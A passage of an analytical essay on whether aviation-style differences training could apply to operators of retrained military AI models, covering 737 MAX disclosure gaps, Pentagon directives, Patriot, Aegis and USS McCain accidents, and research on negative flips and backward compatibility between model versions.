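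The FAA did resist one attempt to loosen the system. The 2025 circular kept the condition that a Level A change must be safe even if the pilot forgets it. In the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Training Differences & Device Levels Requirements* (2021), the industry committee ACT ARC had suggested dropping that condition, arguing that a new limit in the flight manual can matter a great deal for safety and still be easy to learn by reading. That is true, but a limit that is easy to learn can still be hard to remember in an emergency.

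### Europe's operational suitability data

Training requirements have a firmer legal status in Europe than in the United States. Since 2014, a manufacturer seeking a type certificate from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has also needed approval for its operational suitability data, which include the minimum syllabus for a type rating and the training for differences between variants. These data become part of the type certificate, and airlines must follow the elements marked as mandatory. In the United States, training requirements go into the board's separate report.

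The European arrangement ties training more closely to the design, because a manufacturer must update the training data when a design change affects them. But it wouldn't have exposed MCAS, since even legally binding training data can omit something the manufacturer never listed. The arrangement was already in force when EASA approved the MAX, and Boeing had planned to present MCAS to the agency as part of speed trim.

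Regulators also rely on much of the same evaluation work. Transport Canada used the FAA's circular for its own 737 evaluations and harmonised its report as far as possible with those of the FAA, EASA and Brazil. This saves effort and gives airlines consistent rules, but it makes each authority less useful as an independent check on the others. Authorities can still group aircraft differently, as Canada divides the 737 family among three type-rating designators while the FAA uses one.

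### Has disclosure improved?

The draft report on the 737-10 is mildly encouraging because the FAA requires ground training on a new system, Enhanced Angle of Attack. The training covers how the system works, what it displays and how the checklists differ from those for aircraft without it. The FAA rated this training Level A but did not evaluate what happens when a pilot used to the new system moves to an aircraft that lacks it.

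Two incidents on MAX aircraft already in service are less encouraging. In December 2023 a bird went into the left engine of Southwest Airlines flight 554 near New Orleans, and smoke filled the cockpit. The engine, a LEAP-1B made by CFM International, has a load reduction device, which limits the vibration that a badly damaged engine passes to the airframe. When the device activates, oil can leak onto hot engine parts, and the resulting smoke can enter the ventilation system.

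The first officer could no longer see the captain clearly, according to Aviacionline's *US NTSB warns of smoke risk in 737 MAX cockpit*. The captain considered flying by the head-up display alone. The smoke cleared quickly after the first officer pulled the engine's fire switch, which closed a valve and kept out more contaminated air. A similar event had happened on another Southwest MAX earlier that year. In 2024, pilots told FlightGlobal that until recently they hadn't known the device existed.

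In June 2025 the NTSB urgently recommended that the FAA make sure airlines inform their crews. It also wanted Boeing and CFM to finish a software change that would limit the smoke, and regulators to require it. The FAA and Boeing agreed with the recommendations, and Southwest said that after the 2023 events it had told its crews about the effects of certain bird strikes, according to iTiger's *US safety board wants warnings on Boeing 737 MAX engines*. CFM said it was "aligned" with the NTSB and already working on the device with aircraft manufacturers. Boeing didn't expect the software to be certified and available until early 2026, according to Mexico Business News' *NTSB Calls for LEAP-1B Fixes; Boeing Plans Update by 1Q26*.

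The other incident was the loss of a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, from an Alaska Airlines 737-9 on 5 January 2024. As air rushed out of the cabin, the cockpit door flew open. Boeing had designed it to open in a rapid decompression, but Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, said that nobody had told the crew. She said Boeing would change the manual.

Neither case is a fair test of the 2020 act, because Boeing and CFM had designed these features before Congress passed it. Neither feature steers the aircraft, so the rule on uncommanded changes to the flight path would not obviously apply. The circular also covers any failure that could have hazardous or catastrophic results. That might include smoke thick enough to hide the instruments, but only if the manufacturer had foreseen it and rated it that severely.

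The cases suggest that the long review of the MAX, which concentrated on its flight controls, did not lead anyone to search the rest of the aircraft for automatic functions that pilots had never heard of. The crews of both flights learned of these functions when the functions activated.

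## What happens to operator training now when weapon software changes?

When the US armed forces change the software in an autonomous weapon, they have to test the weapon again but don't have to decide whether its operators need more training. Pentagon policy requires the services to certify that they have trained their operators and to review the training "periodically". No clause specifically requires them to do either when the software changes.

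Some parts of the military train operators on particular software versions, including the Army for its Patriot air-defence missiles and the Navy for its Aegis warships. Even so, people died in accidents in 1991, 2003 and 2017 in which operators did not know something important about the equipment they were using.

### What a software change triggers

The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which also contains the American definitions of autonomous weapons. In the text that took effect in January 2023, the Department of Defense sets different requirements for different kinds of change:

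| Change to the weapon | Requirement for the weapon | Requirement for its operators |
|---|---|---|
| Any change after the initial operational test | Tests that critical safety features have not degraded | Nothing specific |
| A new or revised operating state | Extra tests of behaviour in that state, as the Pentagon's head of operational testing directs | Nothing specific |
| A change in how the weapon moves between states | Possibly a new operational test of the whole system | Nothing specific |
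| Algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures that differ substantially and fall outside the earlier approval | A new review by senior officials, before formal development and again before fielding | Reviewers verify that adequate training exists and that operators use it |

The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". For a drone, the states might be searching, tracking a vehicle and waiting for permission to fire. This scheme suits retraining poorly, because version 5 may go through the same states in the same order as version 4 but start mistaking tractors for artillery. Testers are also supposed to identify "other relevant changes", which could include a new pattern of mistakes, but the directive doesn't specify what should happen once they find one.

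A check of critical safety features could also miss the problem. The function that keeps a drone inside its assigned area may still work perfectly after retraining has made the drone worse at recognising ambulances.

The senior review is the most demanding step, and it isn't clear when retraining would require one. The directive doesn't say whether new weights in identical code count as a changed algorithm. If an enemy has started welding cages onto its tanks, the expected countermeasures have changed, and that might be a stronger reason for a new review than the retraining. Either way, the difference has to be substantial, and a service that retrains a model every few weeks will probably regard each change as small.

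Many weapons never go through this review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, including a drone that draws a box around a vehicle and leaves the decision to a person, although that person depends heavily on knowing when the box is likely to be wrong. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other equipment are exempt too, which presumably covers Patriot in its usual role. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

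In March 2019, more than six years after the Pentagon first issued the directive, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. DefenseScoop (2023) cited that statement in an article about the department's silence on reviews since the directive's 2023 update. Under the directive, a large enough software change sends operator training to very senior officials for review, but it is hard to tell whether this has ever happened.

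### Certified once, reviewed "periodically"

The military services are mainly responsible for training operators. They must certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics. They must also set up and periodically review training that lets operators and commanders understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy".

That is a good description of what someone needs to know about a model, but the directive sets no interval for the reviews and names no event that should trigger an early one. A service could comply by reviewing its course every two years, even if it released ten versions of the model in between. Even if a review improves the course, the directive doesn't require people who took the old one to return for the new one.

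Operators can keep using a weapon after its software changes unless someone in the service decides otherwise, whereas the airline rule requires pilots to take the full course unless the FAA approves less.

One clause could support a stricter reading. It requires combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a field such as special operations, to use these weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing, certification and operator training. A lawyer could argue that a commander who uses version 5 with operators trained on version 4 breaks that rule. The argument would probably have little practical effect, because the commander may not know that the model has changed.

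### A revision that is overdue

President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* called it a relatively obscure document that had become central to an argument about using AI in military operations. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI mandate*, published in the week of the deadline, argued that the Pentagon had a chance to solve a harder problem that definitions could not resolve.

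There was no sign of a published revision by early December, so the January 2023 text, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed in March as the latest, still seems to apply.

Congress may add its own instructions. Liang reports that the House version of the defence bill would also require the Pentagon to update the directive. The House version covers many of the same issues as the Senate version but is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion.

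Much of the debate about the revision concerns what counts as an autonomous weapon. CSIS, for instance, argues that the update will matter only if it changes that definition. Operators would benefit more from a sentence requiring a service to decide, for each new version, whether they need further training. The one CSIS proposal that would help them is to build the new software into training and exercises from the start, so that doctrine and tactics don't lag years behind. That would expose people to the software earlier, but it wouldn't require anyone to check what they still understood after an update.

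### What testers have to find out about users

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Manual 5000.101, 2024) is much more relevant to retraining. It applies mainly to models that learn from labelled examples, as in the tank-recognition case. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) until test methods for them mature.

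Under the manual, testing must keep pace with the model's development and continue after the weapon enters service. Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train the model, and track its versions. The programme manager must set the criteria for new tests in the field. Testers also keep a separate set of data that developers never see, so that a model can't do well simply because its developers prepared it for the test.

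The manual warns that developers who run the same training procedure twice on the same data can end up with different models, because training involves some chance. It also warns that a model may behave differently after engineers compress or convert it to run on another platform. Two drones running "version 5" could therefore behave differently. Anyone who qualifies operators by version number would have to make sure that the number referred to the same behaviour on every drone.

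The manual is most useful where it covers the people who use the system. Testers have to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, including outside the conditions it was designed for. They also have to check whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and can react in time, and whether the instructions are adequate. Boeing would have learned a great deal from running tests like these with ordinary airline crews and a realistic sensor fault.

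Testers must also help evaluate any change in effectiveness that a model update causes. If they repeated the user tests for each update, they would have most of the information they needed to decide on differences training. But the Pentagon's manual is about judging the weapon, so a finding that soldiers can no longer predict how version 5 will behave would count against version 5. The manual doesn't say that the finding should also lead to a new lesson or check for the soldiers, and it doesn't assign anyone to make that decision, which the FAA gives to a board.

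The same gap exists when a unit returns to an earlier version of the software. Testers are to support ways of reverting if a new version causes trouble in the field. A unit could then be back on version 4 overnight, even if some of its operators joined after version 5 arrived and have used only that version.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers earlier stages of testing, says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output. It adds that the rapid pace of changes makes it even harder to generalise from one set of results. Test results for version 4 and an operator's experience with it are therefore both weak evidence of how version 5 will behave.

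The guidebook also describes the development of these systems as closely coupled to their concept of employment, the plan for how troops will use them. If a new model changes that plan, some of what operators learned in training will be wrong, even if the screen looks the same.

It is unclear how far programmes follow such guidance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 military AI projects, including some that identify targets. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the guidelines are a memo that encourages monitoring, so this doesn't prove neglect. But a programme that doesn't monitor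 its model will have trouble telling operators when the model's behaviour has changed. The Pentagon office that helps to teach the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February.

### Patriot builds and Aegis baselines

The armed forces already link training to software versions in some older systems, where big updates arrive years apart.

Patriot is a ground-based system that finds aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. The Army updates its software in "post-deployment builds", such as PDB-7 and PDB-8. Soldiers try out a major build in a user test, and units train on it when they receive it. Crews also have to pass a series of gunnery exercises and repeat them on a schedule.

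This is a fairly good model, but training operators on a software build doesn't guarantee that they learn it. In the early 2010s, after user tests of more than one build, the Pentagon's operational testing office reported that the training did not prepare operators for complex engagements.

Aegis, the combat system on the US Navy's destroyers and cruisers, has major versions called baselines, which can differ between ships of the same class. The Navy's Aegis school at Dahlgren, Virginia, teaches courses for particular baselines. After a major modernisation, a ship's own crew operates the new equipment in combat system qualification trials, often firing live missiles. The trials test the installation and the crew together, which is closer to the FAA's Level E than to issuing a release note.

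A ship may spend many months in a yard for such an upgrade, which leaves time to train the crew. Nobody could run trials like these every time a drone's model is retrained.

### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The GAO's report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), traced the failure to an error in how the software kept time.

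Once Patriot's radar had detected an object, the software predicted where it would be next and searched only a small window around that point. The prediction depended on the time, which the computer counted in tenths of a second and multiplied by 0.1 to convert to seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, but the computer stored only 24 of them, so it lost about 0.000000095 seconds every tenth of a second.

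The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, which is 3.6 million ticks:

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud covers more than half a kilometre in that time. The GAO calculated that the window would be off by 55 metres after eight hours, 137 metres after 20 and 687 metres after 100. After about 20 hours, Patriot could no longer track a Scud.

The mathematician Robert Skeel suggested in *SIAM News* in 1992 that an incomplete software improvement caused the failure. The software needed only the interval between two clock readings, and a slow clock should have put both off by the same amount, so the errors should have cancelled. In his account, programmers had added a more accurate conversion in only some of the places that needed it. The software then compared an accurate time with an inaccurate one, and the errors no longer cancelled.

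The Army knew about the problem two weeks before the attack. On 11 February its Patriot office received Israeli data showing a shift after eight hours of continuous use. Programmers had corrected the software by 16 February. On 21 February the office sent users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the window and that a fix was coming. The message didn't define a very long run time. Officials assumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

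Restarting the computer took a minute or two and reset the clock, so a message telling the crew to restart it every eight hours would probably have solved the problem. The FAA would call such a message Level A training. Written instructions alone are not usually enough for a dangerous fault, but they might have been here if somebody had included the restart interval.

The original design contributed too. The Army had intended Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, which are much slower than Scuds, and expected batteries to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. The crew at Dhahran was using it against faster targets and running it for longer in one place, and under those conditions a rounding error that would otherwise have been harmless became fatal.

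Qualifying the crew on their software version wouldn't have helped by itself, because nobody knew about the error when they trained. When somebody finds a fault in a version, any such scheme needs a way to reach everyone qualified on that version and tell them exactly what to do until the next one arrives.

### The friendly aircraft of 2003

The Army had greatly improved Patriot by the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the system engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. It also shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

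The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad because they covered the many such missiles in use worldwide rather than the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the airspace than they should have had. They believed a missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

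The board considered the crew fully trained, but their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on how to spot false alarms. They had learned how to operate the system but not when to doubt it, a distinction that is useful for anyone designing a qualification.

The F/A-18 shootdown involved a different mistake, in which the software reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. In *Army of None* (2018), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre describes an order to bring the launchers to a ready state while the system was in automatic mode. The order was meant to prepare the battery, but it also allowed the system to fire on its own. On this account, the people involved knew each setting but overlooked their combined effect.

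The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, which leaves people no time to think. But in 2003 there were few enemy missiles, and friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With that many flights, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone eventually. The panel wanted more operator control, which would require changes to the software and displays as well as to training.

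John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the Army, put more of the blame on the institution. He wrote that prewar tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified objects, and that neither later software nor operator training had dealt with this properly. If so, people inside the Army knew about the problem, as people inside Boeing knew about MCAS, but the crews did not.

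### Was Aegis better?

Scharre and Hawley contrast Patriot with Aegis, which can also fire automatically. Aegis crews write and approve rules, known as doctrine statements, that determine what the system may do without them. A captain who has chosen those rules for a mission is likely to have a clearer idea of how their system will react than a Patriot lieutenant who has learned to trust factory settings. Aegis ships also tend to have more experienced people in charge.

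In July 1988 the US Navy's Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's equipment worked, and its recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members under stress misread it and reported that the aircraft was descending towards them.

This comparison can't show which training is better, because Patriot and Aegis work in different surroundings and have had only a few accidents each. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both aviators ejected and survived. Still, operators probably understand an automatic weapon better by writing its rules themselves than by reading about it. Nobody can write the rules for a retrained model, because its behaviour comes from its weights, so operators can decide where and when it may act but have to discover how it behaves.

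### Sailors from another ship

Early on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was approaching Singapore in heavy traffic. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed, and ordered a second sailor to take over the speed. While moving the speed controls to the second sailor's console, the crew accidentally moved the steering there too. The controls in front of the helmsman no longer did anything, so the helmsman mistakenly reported that the ship had lost steering.

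The captain ordered the ship to slow down. The throttles for its two propeller shafts were no longer linked on the touchscreen, so the second sailor slowed only one shaft, which helped swing the ship to the left. About three minutes after the helmsman's report, the ship crossed in front of the tanker Alnic MC. Ten sailors died in the collision.

Several of the sailors at the controls were on loan from a cruiser, USS Antietam, whose steering system differed significantly from the McCain's. The Navy's report, published that November, found that they hadn't received enough training to make up for the differences. In FAA terms, this was like moving pilots from a base aircraft to a candidate aircraft without a differences table or a course. The Navy had still qualified them for the job. A check on board might not have caught the problem, because the most senior officer responsible for training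 standards on the ship did not understand how to transfer steering between consoles.

The NTSB, which investigates major marine accidents as well as air crashes, blamed the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also criticised the design, because the backup steering mode the crew was using let one console take control without the other's agreement, and the display did little to make the change obvious. Many of the bridge crew were short of sleep.

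In 2019, the NTSB recommended that the Navy require helmsmen on destroyers with this bridge system to demonstrate proficiency in all its functions at every console, which is very like a version-specific qualification. The Navy also decided to replace the touchscreen throttles with physical ones after sailors across the fleet said they preferred them.

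## Can the differences between two versions of a retrained model be listed?

Developers can list only some of the differences. They can list what they did to a model, such as the images they added to its training data. They can also run both versions on the same test and list the mistakes each one makes. But they can't list every situation in which version 5 will behave differently from version 4, because nobody chose those differences.

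The difficulty of listing what retraining has changed is the main technical obstacle to copying the FAA's scheme. Boeing's engineers designed MCAS, so someone could describe it in a row of a differences table. Retraining can change every weight in a model, and a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of weights, according to the Department of Defense's 2025 testing guidebook. Nobody can tell from the weights how the model's behaviour has changed, so developers have to measure it.

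### What developers can write down

Some differences are as easy to list as a relocated radio panel in a cockpit. Developers know which images they added, whether they introduced a new label and whether they changed the code around the model. *Update Opacity* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems that change, points out that a user's understanding can also be outdated by a redesigned interface, an update to other software the system depends on, or a new oversight procedure. People make all of these changes deliberately, so a release note can list them.

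A release note can also cover a shift in the model's scores, which may matter more to operators than any new label. Lunit INSIGHT CXR checks chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis and gives each image an abnormality score. Clinics pick a cut-off and send patients who score above it for further tests. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* found that a newer version detected the disease better than its predecessor, mainly in older men with a history of tuberculosis, but also gave higher scores.

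*Beyond overall accuracy*, a paper on AI screening for tuberculosis, reports that the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61 between two versions of a program. With the old cut-off, specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the program correctly clears, fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. A clinic that installed the newer version and kept the old cut-off would have sent about 77 of every 100 people without tuberculosis for tests, instead of 54. With a new cut-off that restored 90% sensitivity, the newer version's specificity was not significantly higher than the older one's.

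A drone operator who ignores any box with a confidence below 0.5 is also using a cut-off, perhaps without realizing it. Developers could measure the shift and give operators a list of differences that includes the new score corresponding to the old 0.5. That entry would be short, accurate and useful.

### Counting the answers that got worse

The rest of the list has to come from tests in which both versions label the same images. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that are negative flips. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) proposes a related measure of backward compatibility, the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right.

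Take a hypothetical test of 1,000 images:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 93% because the new model corrects 60 old mistakes and makes 30 new ones. The negative flip rate is therefore 30/1,000, or 3%, and backward compatibility is 870/900, or 96.7%. These can't be worked out from accuracy alone, because the same rise is possible with any number of negative flips from zero to 70.

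These figures still don't show which 30 images flipped, which is what an operator most needs to know. Suppose 50 of the images show ambulances and version 4 labelled all 50 correctly. Its operators have learned that a vehicle marked as a military truck is never an ambulance, so they no longer zoom in to check. If the flips are spread evenly over the test, version 5 gets one or two ambulances wrong. If all 30 are ambulances that version 5 marks as military trucks, it gets only 20 of the 50 right.

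In that second case, accuracy on ambulances has dropped from 100% to 40%, while accuracy on everything else has risen from 89.5% to 95.8%. Both cases have the same overall figures (93% accuracy, 3% negative flips and 96.7% compatibility), so an official who saw only those figures could not tell a harmless update from one that might kill patients.

A useful comparison therefore needs separate results for each kind of object and each set of conditions, and it has to account for how operators use the model's answers. Bansal and colleagues call an update globally compatible if it causes no negative flips, and locally compatible if it causes none in the cases where a particular user trusts the model. A flip does little harm on images that operators always check for themselves. Developers can count flips in a laboratory, but they have to watch operators at work to learn which flips matter, and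 operators may differ in when they trust the model.

### How people cope with an updated model

Bansal and colleagues used an online game to test the effect of new errors. Paid workers inspected 150 imaginary objects with the help of an AI called Marvin, which labelled each one as defective or not. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the right answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every label also earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

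Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Some workers got a version whose errors were a subset of the old ones, such as only small blue squares, and they did better than before. Others got a version that made new kinds of error, and they did worse than workers whose Marvin had never improved, because they had to learn the new pattern first.

A worker who knew the old version's pattern of errors perfectly would accept 80% of the labels, all of them correct, and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. If the worker kept the same habits with the new version, that average could fall as low as 0.2 cents (0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). This would happen if all of the new version's errors, 15% of objects, were among the labels the worker had learned to accept.

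Workers in the game could not judge an object themselves, whereas a soldier can look at the picture. But the workers learned the result of their choice after each object, which helped them adjust. A drone operator may never find out whether the vehicle was a truck, and so could keep the old habits for much longer.

There is little reason to expect operators to notice for themselves that a model has changed, though it would help if they did. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) asked 252 people to use face-recognition software to identify portraits from the American Civil War. Each person did eight searches. The researchers randomly assigned one of two Microsoft models, released in 2017 and 2021, to each search, and asked after each one whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

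People were right 48.87% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57% of cases where the model had changed and 62% where it hadn't. Yet the models were very different. In a small benchmark test, the older model returned about 378 candidates per portrait and the newer one about 20.

The portrait usually changed from one search to the next, so people couldn't easily tell whether different results came from the model or the portrait. Operators in the field would have the same difficulty, because they rarely see the same scene twice. The study's participants also knew that the model might change, because the researchers kept asking about it.

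Participants rated the newer model as more accurate without knowing which one they had, but it helped them only slightly. They found 63% of the true matches with the newer model and 56% with the older one, and were no better at rejecting false matches. Believing that the model had changed also made almost no difference to how carefully they worked. A message that only announces "version 5 installed" may therefore achieve very little.

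### How many correct answers do real updates lose?

Retraining can cause far more flips than the 3% in the example. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 200 cases, retrained them on 5,000, and compared the two versions on three tasks: predicting reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. The retrained version was better overall every time, but backward compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. At 40%, the new classifier misjudged 60% of the cases the old one had got right. A model trained on only 200 cases is unusually unstable, so a mature weapon model would probably do much better.

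Large models lose correct answers too. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of small language models that anyone can download. These are some of their results for multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro), school maths (GSM8K) and competition maths (MATH):

| Update | Test | Accuracy gain (points) | Correct answers lost |
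|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro | 2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K | 3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH | 1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | GSM8K | 35.6 | 32 of 657 (4.9%) |

Sheng and Lu report flips as a share of the questions the old model answered correctly, so their percentages are higher than they would be under the original definition, which uses all cases. By that definition, the 365 flips in the first row are about 12% of the 3,000 questions.

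The accuracy gain is a poor guide to the number of flips, and the old model's reliability seems to matter more. Qwen2.5 answered only about 42% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, which a new model can easily fail to repeat. It solved about nine in ten of the GSM8K problems, and Qwen3 also solved nearly all of those. Target-recognition software fit to field should be closer to the GSM8K case. But these are language models, and some of the updates replaced the whole model, so the figures are better evidence of what can happen than of what a weapons developer should expect.

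Ordinary training allows flips because it penalizes a mistake on the training data equally whether or not the old model made it. Chance adds more flips, since even presenting the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model, according to Hatherley's *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025).

Adding a class can also cause flips among the existing ones. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci et al., 2025) attributes this to smaller margins between neighbouring classes. New classes push the existing ones closer together, so a slight shift in a boundary can make the model wrong where it used to be confidently correct.

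Developers could find out how much of the change is due to chance by training version 4 twice on the same data and counting the pictures that the two resulting models classify differently. If version 5 differs from version 4 by about as much as those two models differ from each other, the new pictures of caged tanks explain little of the change. A release note that described only those pictures would be true but would leave out most of the differences.

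Hatherley calls the resulting problem "update opacity", meaning that users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. So when two versions disagree, users can't assume the newer one is right. In the 1,000-image example, exactly one version is right on 90 images, and on 30 of those it is the old version. An operator who remembers that version 4 gave a different label for the same scene has a good reason to look again.

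### Searching for the flips

Testers can save work by looking only at disagreements. They run both versions on the same images and ignore those that both versions label the same way. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) mentions this technique, called differential testing, among the methods testers should draw on. In the example, the versions disagree on between 90 and 130 images, depending on how often they make different mistakes on the 40 that both get wrong. People then have to find the true labels for only those images, not for all 1,000. Testers could therefore search many hours of unlabelled drone footage for changes in behaviour.

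The harder step is to turn the flips into a description that an operator can use. If all 30 images show ambulances, someone will notice. But the images may share only a certain angle, a low sun and a particular texture of road, or nothing that a person could name. An operator can't remember a pattern that nobody can put into words, even if every example of it has been saved.

Counting flips also requires each case in the old results to match one in the new results. In *Training the diagnostic artificial intelligence in thyroid sonography*, researchers ran an updated program on stored scans from 110 patients. The old version had analysed 176 nodules and the new one analysed 194, because it was better at separating nodules that lay close together. Version 5 of a target-recognition model may likewise draw two boxes where version 4 drew one. Testers need a rule for matching the boxes before they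 can count flips, and the count will depend on the rule they choose.

Some losses don't appear on ordinary test images. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes "robustness negative flips", in which deliberate alterations to a particular input fool the updated model but did not fool the old one. Version 5 might recognise a tank in normal photographs as well as version 4 did, yet be easier to fool with a painted pattern. An enemy who tries many patterns could discover this weakness before the operators do.

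Flips can also occur when the model itself doesn't change. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures those that occur when developers replace a question-answering system's search component with one trained separately. Replacing a drone's camera or image-compression software would call for the same kind of comparison.

If testers can't find all the flips in advance, the software might at least warn an operator when one is likely. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, such as low confidence or a large difference between the two models' outputs, but no single one worked across all the tasks and updates. They scored each sign by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen non-flip, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

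On the MMLU-Pro questions that the old model got right, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85, which is quite good. But an operator in the field can't filter out the questions the old model got wrong, and on the full set the score dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63. A warning that weak would mostly interrupt people for no reason, and they would soon learn to ignore it.

### What a clean test can prove

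Suppose testers take 3,000 images of ambulances that version 4 labels correctly, and version 5 gets every one right. If its true flip rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a true rate of 1 in 1,000, that is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A model with a flip rate of 1 in 1,000 would get through 3,000 test cases without a flip only about 5% of the time, and a model with a higher rate would do so less often. Testers who see no flips can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 1 in 1,000, but not that it is zero. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the flip rate after n cases without a flip is 3/n.

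A rate of 1 in 1,000 may not be good enough. It would have meant about 41 misclassified flights over the 41,000 friendly sorties of the 2003 Iraq campaign.

The limit also applies only to the group that testers sampled. If a general test includes 50 ambulances and none of them flip, the flip rate for ambulances could still be as high as about 6%. To lower the limit to 1 in 1,000 for each of 20 kinds of vehicle in each of five kinds of weather and light, testers would need 100 sets of 3,000 images, or 300,000 in all. They could reuse many of these images for the next release, but someone would have to collect them first, and pictures of ambulances in fog near a front line are scarce.

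The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand frames from one drone's flight past one ambulance are closer to a single trial than to 3,000. Repeated attempts also weaken the result, and the Department of Defense manual allows developers to repeat training until the model reaches the required performance. Suppose 20 candidate models each have a true flip rate of 1 in 1,000, and each is tested on its own set of 3,000 images. Each has about a 5% chance of passing without a flip, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A candidate that passes has to be tested again on new images before its result is good evidence of a low flip rate.

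Even a perfect test is evidence of performance only in conditions like those tested. This limit is familiar in engineering, but it is more serious for weapons because the enemy helps choose the conditions. For example, an enemy who learns that version 5 recognises tanks well on roads will keep its tanks off the roads.

Mathematical proof can partly replace sampling, and the Department of Defense guidebook recommends formal methods as a complement to physical tests. A proof can cover every input of a precisely defined kind, such as every slight change in the brightness of an image. But nobody can define "every photograph of an ambulance" precisely enough to prove anything about all of them.

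Testers could still record their findings in a table like the FAA's differences table, with a row for each kind of object and condition, but it would be harder to verify what a missing row means. An engineer who finds no row for the landing gear can check the drawings to confirm that it is the same on both aircraft. If there were no row for ambulances in snow, testers could only check for a difference by running both versions of the model on more pictures of ambulances in snow.

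### Training a model to keep its old answers

Developers can make the list shorter by training the new model to avoid negative flips. Bansal and colleagues did this by changing the quantity that training tries to reduce. Normally that is the loss L, a measure of error on the training cases. They added a penalty D, which equals the loss on cases that the old model got right and zero on all the others:

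L_c = L + λD

Each case that the old model got right counts 1 + λ times, so with λ = 1 an error there counts double. In the paper's tests, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but pushing compatibility beyond a certain point reduced accuracy noticeably.

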